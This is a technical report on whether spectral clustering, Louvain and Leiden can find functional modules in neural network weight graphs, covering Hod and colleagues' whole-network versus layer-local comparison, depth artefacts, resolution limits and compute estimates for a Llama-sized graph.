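The proofs that spectral clustering is accurate all assume strong communities. Peng, Sun and Zanetti (2014), in *Partitioning Well-Clustered Graphs*, showed that it comes close to the best partition for a wide class of graphs, whereas earlier results had covered only graphs generated by random models. Macgregor and Sun (2022), in *A Tighter Analysis of Spectral Clustering, and Beyond*, weakened the conditions and found that using fewer than k eigenvectors to find k groups sometimes gives better results. They showed that the misplaced share of the graph is at most a constant times ρ/λ, where ρ is the share of edge weight that leaves the worst group in the best partition and λ is the (k + 1)-th eigenvalue.

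In the pruned MNIST networks, an average of 71% to 74% of a group's edge weight goes to other groups. The average of all n eigenvalues is 1, so λ cannot be much above 1 when k is small. Unless spectral clustering missed a far better partition, ρ/λ is therefore at least about 0.7, and the bound allows most of the graph to be in the wrong group.

Macgregor's faster algorithm has stricter requirements. His theorem assumes groups of similar volume and a ρ of at most a constant times ε/log(n/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the limit on ρ at ε = 0.1 is about 1% for the 1,818-node network and 0.6% for graph A. Weak communities could also make the algorithm itself fail. If the second to twelfth eigenvalues of graph A were all near 0.7, 108 multiplications would shrink their eigenvectors by a factor of about 10²⁰, which is beyond the precision of ordinary arithmetic.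 Only the first eigenvector would remain, and it contains no information about communities. Fewer multiplications would avoid this but leave more of the unwanted eigenvectors in place.

The synthetic tests do not cover such cases. In the first of Macgregor's experiments on random graphs with planted clusters, a node had on average 40 edges inside its cluster and about one leading out of it. Every algorithm recovered the clusters correctly, but only about 2% of the edge weight left each cluster, compared with more than 70% in the trained classifiers.

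## Whole-network and layer-local partitions of the same networks

The cost estimates for Llama were for running spectral clustering on the whole graph at once, which produces a whole-network partition. A layer-local partition instead divides each layer separately. This needs much less memory but can't group neurons from different layers together. Hod and colleagues tried both on the same image classifiers.

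A weight graph has no edges within a layer, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out, so Hod and colleagues gave the algorithm each layer together with its adjacent layers. The algorithm tends to group two neurons together if they have strong weights to the same neurons in the adjacent layers.

They computed both whole-network and layer-local partitions on weight graphs and on co-activation graphs, with k = 16 for the smaller networks and k = 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They split every whole-network cluster into subclusters, one for each layer it had neurons in, because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. For example, a cluster with 40 neurons in layer 5 and 25 in layer 6 became two subclusters. In the layer-local runs, they set the number of clusters in each layer to the number of subclusters the whole-network partition had produced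 there.

### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues tested each subcluster mainly for importance and coherence. They measured importance by setting all weights into and out of the subcluster's neurons to zero and recording how far test accuracy fell. For coherence, they used gradient steps to create one image that excites the whole subcluster as strongly as possible, then scored the subcluster by summing its neurons' absolute activations before the nonlinearity. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related features, since a single image can activate them all.

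They then ranked each subcluster against its 19 random controls. The rank gives a percentile p, which is 0.025 for the best of the 20, 0.075 for the second best, and 0.975 for the worst. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of all n subclusters in a network:

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

F would average 0.98 if the subclusters were no different from random sets, and it would be 3.69 if every subcluster ranked above all 19 of its comparison sets. The logarithm weights the best ranks most heavily, so a high F doesn't mean that the typical subcluster is special. For example, if half the subclusters ranked above all their comparison sets and the other half ranked below all of theirs, F would be 1.86, almost twice the chance value.

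For this reason Hod and colleagues also report an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the subcluster's result and μ is the mean result of the random sets it is compared with. A value above 1 means subclusters do more damage, or score higher, than random sets on average.

### The measured comparison

The table gives the Fisher statistics for both scopes. For the smaller networks, they are averages over five training runs.

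| Network | Graph | Accuracy loss, whole network | Accuracy loss, layer-local | Image score, whole network | Image score, layer-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Co-activation | 1.46 | 1.69 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Co-activation | 1.73 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
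| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Co-activation | 1.40 | 1.56 | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 2.15 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Co-activation | 1.89 | 1.66 | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 | 2.23 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Co-activation | – | – | 1.87 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | 1.29 | – | – |
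| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Co-activation | 1.30 | 1.31 | – | – |

Whole-network partitions have the higher value in 11 of the 20 comparisons. On accuracy, their values are higher for all five weight graphs, including VGG-16 (2.54 against 2.15). On the image score, layer-local partitions have the higher value in all four ImageNet comparisons, including the VGG-16 weight graph (1.90 against 1.72). Hod and colleagues concluded that neither type of partition was clearly better, which they found somewhat surprising because a layer-local partition uses no information about the rest of the network.

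The effect measures support that conclusion. For the VGG-16 weight graph, the accuracy effect is 1.205 ± 0.050 for the whole-network partition and 1.168 ± 0.019 for the layer-local one, a difference within the error. On the CIFAR-10 network, the whole-network weight partition has an F of 1.50 but an effect of 0.682, so a typical subcluster did roughly half as much damage as a random set, and only a minority of the subclusters can have been unusually important.

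The groups mostly didn't correspond to image classes. Hod and colleagues compared how much accuracy each class lost when a subcluster was disabled, expecting that disabling a specialized one would hurt some classes far more than others. Only the CIFAR-10 weight graphs gave a significant Fisher statistic on this measure, and VGG-16 scored between 0.49 and 0.70, below chance.

Redundancy might explain part of the positive results. Neurons that do nearly the same job have similar weights and activations, so clustering would group them without finding any larger sub-task. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy is not the sole explanation, partly because networks trained without dropout and L2 regularization, which should have less redundancy, still gave positive results. But their accuracy figures are mixed. Without regularization, F fell from 1.50 to 1.27 for the whole-network weight partition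 and from 1.15 to 0.94 for the layer-local one, while it rose for both co-activation partitions. The image-score figures printed for the unregularized networks are identical to the accuracy figures, which looks like a copying error, so they can't be used as evidence here.

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, repeats the comparison with the same numbers, so it isn't a second experiment. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) raises a separate doubt, because it considered clustering by weights and by gradients and found that neither helped with modularity across clusters. A group can be important and still depend heavily on the rest of the network.

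### What the comparison leaves out

Cutting the clusters by layer makes the comparison fair, but it splits up clusters that span several layers, which only a whole-network partition can provide. Suppose a cluster has pieces in layers 5, 6 and 7, and the test removes one piece at a time. The test can detect the cluster if each piece passes its result to the next, because removing any of them breaks the chain. If the pieces can substitute for each other, removing just one does little, and the test misses the cluster. Hod and colleagues never ablated a cluster across all its layers at once.

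The two scopes also yielded very different numbers of subclusters to test. Under the null hypothesis, 2nF follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of subclusters, so n can be estimated from F and the p-value. For VGG-16's weight graph, the accuracy results (p-values of 3 × 10⁻²³ and 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷) imply about 80 subclusters for the whole-network partition and 330 for the layer-local one. The image-score results give the same estimates.

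Hod and colleagues skipped subclusters that had only one neuron or filled a whole layer. Since both scopes had the same number of groups per layer, about 250 of the whole-network subclusters must have been skipped. At most 13 of these can have filled a layer, so nearly all must have been single neurons. Either most clusters were concentrated in two or three layers with stray neurons elsewhere, or a few huge clusters covered the network and the others were tiny. The whole-network figure of 2.54 therefore describes only a small share of the subclusters.

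The comparison is also limited in scale. Its largest network, VGG-19, has about 144 million parameters, and the graph of its convolutional layers has only 5,504 nodes. VGG-19 is also an image classifier in which each layer feeds only the next. The experiment does not show how the two scopes would compare on a language model.

### When a whole-network partition finds depth

Deep networks pose a further problem for whole-network spectral clustering. In a simple example, a network has $L$ layers of equal width, and every neuron is connected to all neurons in the adjacent layers with weight 1. Multiplying a vector with one entry per neuron by the normalized adjacency matrix $D^{-1}A$ replaces each entry with the average over that neuron's neighbours. This matrix equals the identity minus the normalized Laplacian, so spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of $D^{-1}A$ with the largest eigenvalues.

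Now give all neurons in layer ℓ the same number $x_\ell$, counting layers from 0 to L − 1. In an inner layer, the matrix replaces $x_\ell$ with $(x_{\ell-1}+x_{\ell+1})/2$. In the first and last layers, it copies the number from the only neighbouring layer. Because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, the following lists are eigenvectors:

$$x_\ell=\cos\frac{\pi j\ell}{L-1},\qquad \text{eigenvalue}=\cos\frac{\pi j}{L-1},\qquad j=0,\dots,L-1$$

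The entries of every other eigenvector sum to zero within each layer. Each neuron averages over entire layers, so these eigenvectors have eigenvalue 0. Every positive eigenvalue therefore belongs to a vector that is constant within each layer. The vector for j = 0 has the same value at every neuron, and the others give the algorithm only each neuron's depth.

Llama's graph A is a chain of 65 alternating layers, 33 of residual coordinates and 32 of MLP neurons. If its weights were uniform and it had no skip edges, the same formula would hold despite the two widths, because both neighbours of any inner layer have equal width. The first 32 eigenvectors would be constant within layers. With k = 12, spectral clustering would return roughly twelve bands of consecutive layers, with an n-cut of about 2.1, compared with 11 for a partition that ignored depth. The low n-cut would look like strong modularity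 even though the network had no functional groups.

Shuffled controls protect against this mistake because they keep the depth structure. On ImageNet, for instance, the shuffled versions of ResNet-50 had n-cuts almost as low as the original network's.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* clustered 200 untrained, randomly initialized networks into four groups, and all had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. Four equal groups chosen without regard to depth would have an n-cut of 3. With uniform weights within each layer, cutting the network between the first and second hidden layers and then halving both parts at random gives an n-cut between 2.34 and 2.42, depending on how the initial weights are scaled. Depth alone could therefore account for the whole difference from 3.

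Uneven weights can break the pattern, but in a deep network they must be very uneven. Suppose every layer contains g equal functional groups, and each neuron has a share p of its edge weight with its own group in the adjacent layers. The largest eigenvalue of an eigenvector that separates the groups is then (gp − 1)/(g − 1). For that eigenvector to be among the first twelve in a uniform 65-layer chain, its eigenvalue must exceed cos(11π/64), or about 0.86. This requires p to be above 93% with two groups and above 87% with twelve. In the pruned MNIST networks, only 26% to 29% of a group's edge weight stayed inside the group.

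A larger k reduces the problem, because a chain has only about half as many positive depth eigenvalues as it has layers. Depth could occupy at most three of the 16 eigenvectors for the small fully connected network that Hod and colleagues studied, and at most six of the 32 for their VGG-16. On graph A, k would have to be above 32.

Skip connections keep the depth eigenvectors from coming first only if they reach far enough. Graph B has edges between all pairs of layers. If these edges were all equally strong, every depth eigenvector would have the eigenvalue −1/(L − 1) and come last. If virtual weights weaken with distance, the depth eigenvectors move partway back toward the front. Graph A's skip edges join each coordinate only to its copies at the neighbouring boundaries, so they mostly strengthen the chain of layers. Even if each skip edge weighed as much as all of a coordinate's edges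 to one MLP layer combined, the first 16 eigenvectors would still be constant within layers.

A layer-local graph largely avoids the problem. With three layers, the formula gives the eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1, so no depth vector competes with the groups inside the layer.

### What the layer-local version saves

For graph A, a layer-local run needs one MLP layer and the two stream boundaries next to it. This piece has 22,528 nodes and 117 million edges. It takes 1.9 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card, compared with 60 GB for the whole graph.

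The 32 pieces share no edges, so multiplying by all of them once takes about as many operations as multiplying by graph A once. With 500 products per piece, the pieces take about ten seconds one after another on the accelerator assumed earlier, or 0.3 seconds in parallel on 32 accelerators. If the coordinates also get their own partitions, as in the scheme of Hod and colleagues, every edge belongs to two pieces and the total number of operations doubles.

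The larger saving comes when the groups are small, because each pass of k-means takes about nk² steps. With groups of about 60 nodes, each piece has only about 375 groups, so a pass over all 32 pieces takes 10¹¹ steps, almost 600 times fewer than a pass over all of graph A. The eigenvectors of one piece fill 68 MB, compared with 48 GB for the whole graph.

Testing the groups can take far more computation than finding them, whether the partition covers the whole network or a single layer. For VGG-16, comparing each of 330 subclusters with 19 random ones means measuring accuracy 6,600 times. On ImageNet's usual 50,000 validation images, at about 15.5 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, this would take the same accelerator 28 hours. Clustering the graph of 1.6 million edges takes a few billion operations, or well under a second.

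### Linking groups across layers

A layer-local partition doesn't show which group in layer 5 corresponds to which group in layer 6. Network scientists have studied a similar problem in multilayer networks, but their usual methods don't fit neurons because each neuron exists in only one layer. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review, notes that most community detection in this field assumes the same nodes in every layer, as when the same people appear in a network of friends and a network of colleagues. *Multilayer Modularity Belief Propagation To Assess Detectability Of Community Structure* (2019) describes one such method, which relabels each layer's communities so that as few nodes as possible change community from the previous layer. According to *Community Detection in Multiplex Networks* (2019), methods that cluster each layer separately and then merge the results can in principle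 find only "pillar" communities, which contain the same nodes in every layer.

*Structure-Preserving Community In A Multilayer Network* (2019) offers a method for layers with different nodes. The method turns each community into a single node, connects the communities of two layers according to the edges between their members, and pairs those communities. It then extends the chain one layer at a time.

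This takes little computation even for Llama. With about 240 groups of 60 neurons per layer, the pairing takes on the order of 240³ (14 million) steps for each of the 31 pairs of consecutive layers. The weights between groups come from the 6.4 billion virtual weights between consecutive layers, which an accelerator can compute in about a second.

The results are less certain when groups are paired from one layer to the next. If each link independently had a 95% chance of being right, a chain through all 32 layers would be entirely right only about 20% of the time. Pairing also allows each group at most one partner in the next layer, although a group that detects a common feature may feed several. The residual stream also connects each layer to all later ones, not just the next, and finding the best consistent pairing across every pair of layers is NP-hard.

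A second round of clustering avoids the one-partner rule. The 32 layers contain about 7,700 groups in total, and a full table of the weights between these groups takes less than half a gigabyte. An algorithm can divide this small graph of groups into communities that span any number of layers. But the second round can only merge groups, so two neurons that the first round wrongly put together stay together.

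## Louvain and Leiden on graphs with billions of edges

Spectral clustering needs the number of groups in advance, and its k-means step becomes slow when the groups are small. Louvain and Leiden avoid both problems because they find the number of communities as they move nodes to raise modularity or CPM. Researchers have run such methods on graphs of over three billion edges, close to the 3.76 billion of graph A. But most were graphs of links between web pages, which have far fewer edges per node and much stronger communities than a weight graph probably has.

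### How Louvain works

*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain method. Every node starts in its own community. The algorithm visits the nodes in turn, calculates how modularity would change if the node joined each neighbour's community, and makes the move that increases modularity most, if any move increases it. It repeats these sweeps until no node moves. It then merges each community into a single node, replaces the edges between each pair of communities with one edge of their total weight, and keeps the edges inside a community as a self-loop. Blondel and colleagues call the sweeps and the merging together a pass. The algorithm runs another pass on the smaller graph, and stops when a pass changes nothing.

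Staudt and Meyerhenke (2015), in *Engineering Parallel Algorithms for Community Detection in Massive Networks*, give the change in modularity when node i moves from community C to community D. In the notation used here, with γ = 1, it is

$$\Delta Q=\frac{k_{i,D}-k_{i,C}}{m}+\frac{k_i\,(K_C-K_D)}{2m^2}$$

where $k_{i,D}$ is the weight of i's edges into D, $k_i$ is its degree, and $K_C$ and $K_D$ are the degree sums of the two communities, all without i itself. In a weighted graph, m is the total edge weight.

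In the graph of two triangles, nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form the other, and the bridge connects nodes 3 and 4. Node 1 joins node 2 because that raises modularity by 0.102, while joining node 3 would raise it by 0.082. Node 3 then joins both of them. Node 4 joins node 5, but node 5 then moves to node 6, because joining a neighbor of lower degree raises modularity more. Node 4 joins them in the second sweep. Aggregation then reduces the graph to two nodes with one edge between them. Merging these would lower modularity from 0.36 to 0, so the algorithm stops with the two triangles as its communities.

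The formula uses only the node's own edges and one stored total per community. Visiting a node therefore takes work proportional to its degree, and a sweep reads every edge twice. Blondel and colleagues observed that the running time was linear "on typical and sparse data" and that the first pass took most of that time, since later graphs are much smaller. None of their examples took more than four passes.

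### What Leiden adds

Traag and colleagues showed that Louvain can return internally disconnected communities. Suppose the only node connecting two halves of a community moves to another community. No edge now joins the halves, but the remaining nodes may all stay because most of their edge weight is within their own half. Louvain then aggregates both halves into a single node, which it cannot split. Running Louvain again from its own result makes the problem worse, because it moves more of these connecting nodes.

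Traag and colleagues measured how often Louvain produces badly connected communities on six real networks. They ran Leiden on each Louvain community separately and counted the communities that it could split, which gives a lower bound on the number that are badly connected. After one run of Louvain, the share was 23% on a network of Amazon products, 16% on the publication database DBLP and 14% on a graph of British web pages. Usually about 1% of communities were disconnected, meaning they were in separate pieces. After further runs, the share of badly connected communities reached 25% on the Amazon network, and the share of disconnected ones reached 16% on DBLP.

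Leiden adds a refinement phase before aggregation. Every node starts alone again and may merge only with other nodes in its community. A merger must raise the score, and both sides must be well enough connected to the rest of the community. Leiden chooses randomly among the permitted mergers, favoring larger gains. The resulting subcommunities become the nodes of the next graph but start grouped into the original communities, so a later step can move part of a community out of it.

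After every run, Leiden guarantees that each community is connected and that merging two communities would not raise the score. Once a run changes nothing, moving any single node would not raise the score. If the runs continue until the partition can no longer change, moving any subset of a community would not raise it either. On a citation network from Web of Science with about 104 million edges, Leiden needed over 750 runs before one changed nothing. The first run took about two minutes and the others about 40 seconds each, for a total of more than eight hours. With the same number of runs and the same speed per edge, graph A would need almost two weeks.

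In graph A, neurons in the same layer have no edges to each other, but each has an edge to every residual coordinate at the two neighbouring boundaries. Adding one of these coordinates therefore connects any set of neurons from that layer. Because Leiden returns only connected communities, it can never return a community of 60 neurons from one layer, however similar their weights are, unless it also includes at least one coordinate.

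Leiden also does less work per run. Louvain keeps visiting every node until none moves, whereas Leiden visits only the nodes in a queue. The queue starts with all nodes in random order, and when a node moves, Leiden adds back only its neighbours outside the new community. On the six real networks, Leiden's first run was between 1.6 and more than 20 times faster than Louvain's, with the largest gain on the largest network.

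Traag and colleagues also generated random graphs with planted communities of 50 nodes. The hardest graph had ten million nodes, an average degree of 10, and 90% of its edges between communities. On a machine with 64 Xeon processors and 1 TB of memory, Louvain's first run took almost 2.5 days and Leiden's took less than ten minutes.

### The largest graphs so far

In 2008, Blondel and colleagues partitioned a web graph of 39 million nodes and 783 million edges in 12 minutes, and one of 118 million nodes and over a billion edges in 152 minutes. Memory limited the size of the graphs more than time did. In 2015, Staudt and Meyerhenke reported that a parallel version of Louvain took 156 seconds on a British web graph of 3.3 billion edges. They ran it with 32 threads on a server with 16 cores and 256 GB of memory.

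Parallel versions give up some exactness. Shi, Dhulipala and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Community Detection via Parallel Correlation Clustering*, proved that reproducing the result of Louvain's one-at-a-time moves is P-complete, which is strong evidence that no parallel algorithm can do it efficiently. Practical versions let many nodes move at once on slightly outdated information, so two unrelated nodes may both join a third and lower the score. In practice this does little harm on ordinary networks. Staudt and Meyerhenke saw only small differences in modularity between single-threaded and multithreaded runs. On graphs of up to billions of edges, Shi and colleagues reached speed-ups of up to 28-fold on a 30-core machine, and up to 3.5-fold over Staudt and Meyerhenke's software.

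Newer work has improved speed more than graph size. In *LD-Leiden*, Bokov, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) used a 96-core server with 512 GiB of memory. Their largest graph, apparently the same British web graph, also has 3.3 billion edges, and they used it only to measure how memory and speed depend on the number of threads. LD-Leiden needed 373 GiB for this graph with one thread and 426 GiB with 64. Their main result is that LD-Leiden ran 49 times faster than a standard Leiden program on graphs that change in 100 small batches. When the whole graph arrived in one batch, LD-Leiden was 2.1 times faster than the standard program, and an earlier dynamic Leiden program was twice as fast as LD-Leiden. The one-batch result is the relevant one here because a trained network's weights are fixed. Bokov and colleagues also list GVE-Leiden, a shared-memory program by Subhajit Sahu, among the systems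 built for fixed graphs.

Graphics processors (GPUs) give the largest speed-ups. Forster (2018), in *Parallel Louvain Community Detection Optimized for GPUs*, measured a 23-fold gain over eight processor threads on a consumer card, although some of his graphs did not fit on the test system. *Accelerating Dynamic Graph Clustering on GPU Architectures with cuGraph* (2026) reports that a run on a patent network fell from 1,397 seconds to 1.4, a 978-fold speed-up, on an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. The network had many snapshots in time, and the two programs used different null models, so the hardware alone does not explain the speed-up. On small static graphs, the ordinary processor was faster. Graph A's 60 GB would just fit on the A100, leaving 20 GB for everything else.

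For larger graphs, programmers spread the work over many machines. *A Comprehensive Review of Community Detection in Graphs* (2023) describes distributed versions of Louvain that handled billions of edges on thousands of processors. In *TeraHAC* (2023), Dhulipala, Łącki and colleagues clustered the largest graph in any of these works, which had 8 trillion edges, almost 80 times as many as graph B. They used an approximate form of hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar clusters and does not optimize modularity or CPM. Existing systems can therefore cluster graphs with as many edges as graph B's 102 billion, but this is not evidence that Leiden can.

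### What changes on graph A

The table compares graph A with the web graph that Staudt and Meyerhenke used. The figures in the rows below the edge counts are calculations, except for the web graph's largest degree.

| | British web graph | Graph A |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 105.9 million | 593,920 |
| Edges | 3.30 billion | 3.76 billion |
| Average degree | 62 | 12,655 |
| Largest degree | 975,419 | 28,672 |
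| Edges read per sweep | 6.6 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Community labels, 4 bytes per node | 424 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Working arrays, 32 threads, 8 bytes per node | 27 GB | 0.15 GB |

A single sweep should be no slower on graph A, and may well be faster. The labels of all its nodes fit in a processor's cache, so looking up a neighbour's community is quick. Web graphs have a few enormous hubs that keep one thread busy while others wait, whereas nearly all MLP neurons in graph A have the same degree. At Staudt and Meyerhenke's overall rate of 21 million edges a second, a complete run would take three minutes.

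Memory is also manageable. LD-Leiden stores a hierarchy of graphs, and Bokov and colleagues give a formula for its maximum size. With five levels, and with each edge counted in both directions (the reading that fits their measurements), the formula gives about 450 GB for graph A, slightly less than for the web graph. But graph A itself could be stored more compactly. Its neighbouring layers are fully connected, so a program needs no list of neighbours and could keep the weights as ordinary matrices, which would take 7.5 GB at two bytes per weight. Standard community detection programs expect lists of edges, so somebody would have to write one that uses matrices.

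The weakest part of the three-minute estimate is its assumption that graph A needs about as many sweeps as a web graph. The web graphs of 2008 had modularities of about 0.98, so almost all of their edges lay inside communities. In the pruned MNIST classifiers, 71% to 74% of a group's edge weight left the group. Traag and colleagues found that Louvain slows down sharply as more edges cross between communities. On their hardest graph, which had only 50 million edges, Louvain spent about 4,300 microseconds per edge, compared with one to nine on the web graphs of 2008. At that rate, Louvain would take half a year on graph A. Leiden, at up to 12 microseconds per edge, would take about half a day. Both projections are crude because the benchmark is sparse and has many more nodes than graph A, but they show how much the running time can depend on the strength of the communities.

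Leiden's queue may also lose its advantage. When a web page changes community, a few dozen neighbours return to the queue. When an MLP neuron in graph A changes community, all 8,192 coordinates at the two neighbouring boundaries return, except those already in its new community. When a coordinate moves, up to 28,672 neurons return. In the worst case, 33 moves, 17 by neurons and 16 by coordinates, can return almost the whole graph to the queue. On this graph, the queue therefore saves work only once moves are rare. The real networks are weak evidence for this concern. The densest, with an average degree of 80, had one of the smallest speed-ups (1.6), but so did the sparsest.

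A program for dense graphs could requeue a neighbour only when the change in edge weight is large enough to matter. One neuron accounts for a tiny part of a coordinate's degree, so most requeued neighbours would stay where they are. Parallel moves are less risky for the same reason. A node in graph A is much more likely than a web page to have a neighbour that moves at the same moment, but that neighbour hardly affects its choice. Moving an entire layer at once on a GPU is riskier, because every node in the layer would react to an outdated partition. Shi and colleagues found that updating labels as soon as each node has moved gives better scores than moving all nodes together.

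Later passes probably take little compute. If the first pass leaves 10,000 communities, the next graph has at most 50 million edges, one for each pair of communities. But if the first pass leaves groups of only six or seven nodes, there are about 90,000 communities and up to 4 billion edges, so aggregation would save little.

The first few moves also rest on very little evidence. Every node starts in its own community, so the algorithm can only compare single edges when it first moves a neuron. If the neuron's 8,192 weights followed a bell curve, the largest would be about five times the average size by chance. Sparse graphs have the same problem at first, but each node has few alternatives, and the edges to its own community soon determine where it goes.

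### The resolution limit

In 2007, Fortunato and Barthélemy described the resolution limit, modularity's tendency to merge small communities in large graphs. Blondel and colleagues hoped that Louvain's intermediate levels would avoid this limit. On a ring of 30 cliques of five nodes each, the first pass found the cliques and the second merged them in pairs, so an analyst could use the result of the first pass.

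This is unlikely to help on graph A. Modularity predicts edge weights as if any two nodes could be connected, but a neuron connects only to coordinates at two of the 33 boundaries. All its edge weight is concentrated on those connections, so even an average edge is 32 times heavier than predicted.

Suppose two unrelated groups each contain 46 neurons from the same layer and 14 coordinates from the neighbouring boundaries. If every edge has a weight of 1, there are 1,288 edges between the groups, while modularity predicts only 81. Merging them therefore raises the modularity score, and merging the result with the next group raises it again. In a sparse graph, most pairs of unrelated communities have no edges between them, so merging them cannot raise the score.

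The merging stops only when the communities are bands of consecutive layers, much like the depth bands that spectral clustering finds. With uniform weights, eight bands have a modularity of about 0.77:

$$Q\approx 1-\frac{7}{64}-\frac{1}{8}=0.766$$

Dividing graph A into eight bands of consecutive layers cuts seven of its 64 sets of connections between layers and gives a modularity of 0.77. A reader used to social networks would take that score as a sign of clear communities. For eight functional groups that span all layers to score higher, each would have to keep more than 89% of its edge weight inside the group.

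A higher resolution parameter, γ, can prevent these mergers. For the two groups above, it would have to exceed 16. CPM's γ can be set more directly because CPM ignores the size of the graph. The density between the two groups is 1,288/3,600, or 0.36. If the edges inside each group were 20% heavier than average, the density inside would be 0.44, and CPM would keep the groups apart for any γ between these values. This range is narrow, however, and an analyst who didn't already know the groups would have to try many values of γ, each with a complete run. Shi and colleagues compared modularity with correlation clustering, which in its basic form applies a fixed penalty per pair of nodes, as CPM does, and found that correlation clustering matched known communities better.

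Partitioning each layer separately removes the problem. In the graph of one MLP layer and its two boundaries, every neuron connects to every coordinate. If all weights are equal, no partition of this graph has a modularity above zero, so a positive score must come from differences between the weights, though those differences may be random.

### Many different partitions with almost the same score

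Good, de Montjoye and Clauset argued in 2010 that modularity usually has no single clear maximum. Very many partitions score almost as high as the best one, and they can differ greatly. Traag and colleagues give this as the probable reason Louvain and Leiden reached similar scores on their benchmark graphs.

Weak communities make the problem worse because putting a node in the wrong community barely lowers modularity. Suppose a neuron in graph A has 28% of its edge weight in its own community and 26% in another of about the same size. Moving it to the second lowers modularity by 0.00000004. If a tenth of all MLP neurons moved this way, modularity would fall by about 0.002, ignoring the effect of each move on the others. Misplacing a tenth of the nodes in a web graph would lower modularity much more, because almost all of a page's links lie inside its community. Staudt and Meyerhenke note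 that researchers disagree about the value of an improvement in the third decimal place of modularity. On a graph with weak communities, two quite different groupings of neurons could have scores that differ by only that much.

Blondel and colleagues found that the order in which Louvain visits the nodes has little influence on modularity, and Bokov and colleagues found that LD-Leiden's modularity varied by 0.38% on average when they changed the number of threads. However, Bokov and colleagues note that partitions with equal modularity can still contain different communities, so a stable score does not prove that the partition is stable.

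### Communities too weak to detect

Some communities leave too faint a trace for any known fast algorithm to find. Researchers study this on random graphs with planted communities. In the standard result for g equal groups, fast algorithms can do better than guessing when

$$c\,\lambda^2>1,\qquad \lambda=\frac{gp-1}{g-1}$$

where c is the average degree and p is the share of a node's edges that stay in its group. This λ is the same quantity that decided whether functional groups could compete with depth in spectral clustering.

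The hardest graph of Traag and colleagues has c = 10 and λ of about 0.1, so $c\lambda^2$ is about 0.1. The formula assumes a few large groups, so it applies only loosely to this graph's 200,000 small ones, but each node has on average just one neighbour in its own community. Leiden's ten-minute runtime on this graph is a measure of its speed, and is probably not evidence that it recovers the planted communities.

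Bokov and colleagues measured how well LD-Leiden and the standard Leiden program recovered communities planted in graphs with average degrees from 2 to 64. They used the adjusted Rand index, which compares two partitions by the pairs of nodes that each puts together. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the sparsest graphs, both programs scored close to zero. At degree 16, LD-Leiden scored 0.85 and the standard program 0.48, so one algorithm can miss communities that another finds on the same graph. At degree 64, both scores were almost perfect.

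In an unweighted graph, more edges make communities easier to detect. But in Graph A, every possible edge between neighbouring layers is present, so only the weights carry information. Random-matrix theory gives an estimate for one MLP layer and its two boundaries, assuming the weights are distributed like the absolute values of a normal variable. Two groups that each contain half of the nodes can be detected if weights inside the groups are on average about 0.7% above the overall mean and weights between them about 0.7% below. Density helps here too, because each neuron has thousands of edges to average over.

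Density makes small groups harder to detect. A group of 46 neurons and 14 coordinates contains only 14 of each neuron's 8,192 edges, and random variation in the rest hides them. A spectral method would detect such a group only if the weights inside it were about four times the average. Louvain and Leiden work differently, so this threshold is a guide to the difficulty for them, not a strict limit. It suggests that partitioning graph A into thousands of small groups needs much stronger evidence than partitioning it into two halves.

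Louvain and Leiden return communities even when there are none to detect. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023) lists this as a known weakness of modularity, which finds communities even in random graphs. Spectral clustering did something similar on the shuffled MNIST networks, where it found groups almost as good as those in the trained networks.

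### Comparing repeated runs

Researchers usually check the result by running the algorithm several times with different random seeds and comparing the partitions. They compare them with the adjusted Rand index or with normalized mutual information, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much can be learned about one partition from the other. Computing either measure takes one pass over the nodes to count how often each pair of labels occurs, one label from each partition. With 593,920 nodes this takes a fraction of a second, so even the 190 comparisons among 20 runs add little time.

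The runs take nearly all the time. If one run on graph A took three minutes, 20 would take an hour. Testing whether the agreement is unusual also requires shuffled controls, and 20 runs on each of 100 shuffled networks would take about four days. If weak communities made each run last half a day, the same controls would take almost three years on one machine, and an analyst would have to use fewer controls or a smaller graph.

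An analyst can also combine repeated runs into one partition. Staudt and Meyerhenke put two nodes together only if every run in a set does so, and then cluster the resulting core groups again. On the 3.3-billion-edge web graph, they used this method to combine four runs of a simpler and faster algorithm. This took 219 seconds and gave a slightly lower modularity than their parallel Louvain. Requiring every run to agree breaks up weak communities. If two neurons land together in 70% of runs, independently each time, they will be together in all of ten runs only 3% of the time, and most core groups would shrink to single neurons. A lower threshold, such as half of the runs, keeps more of the weak communities, but the analyst must then count how often pairs of nodes land together. Graph A has 176 billion pairs, so an analyst would count only a sample, or only pairs that share a community in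 at least one run.

Agreement between runs is also limited as evidence. If twenty runs all divided graph A into the same eight bands of layers, they would agree almost perfectly but reveal only the order of the layers.

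## Removing edges before clustering

Sparsification replaces a graph with one that has far fewer edges but keeps chosen properties. If it left graph A with a hundredth of its edges and Leiden's running time fell in proportion, the 20 runs on each of 100 shuffled controls would take between an hour and ten days, instead of four days to almost three years. Whether the sparser graph keeps the communities depends on the rule for keeping edges.

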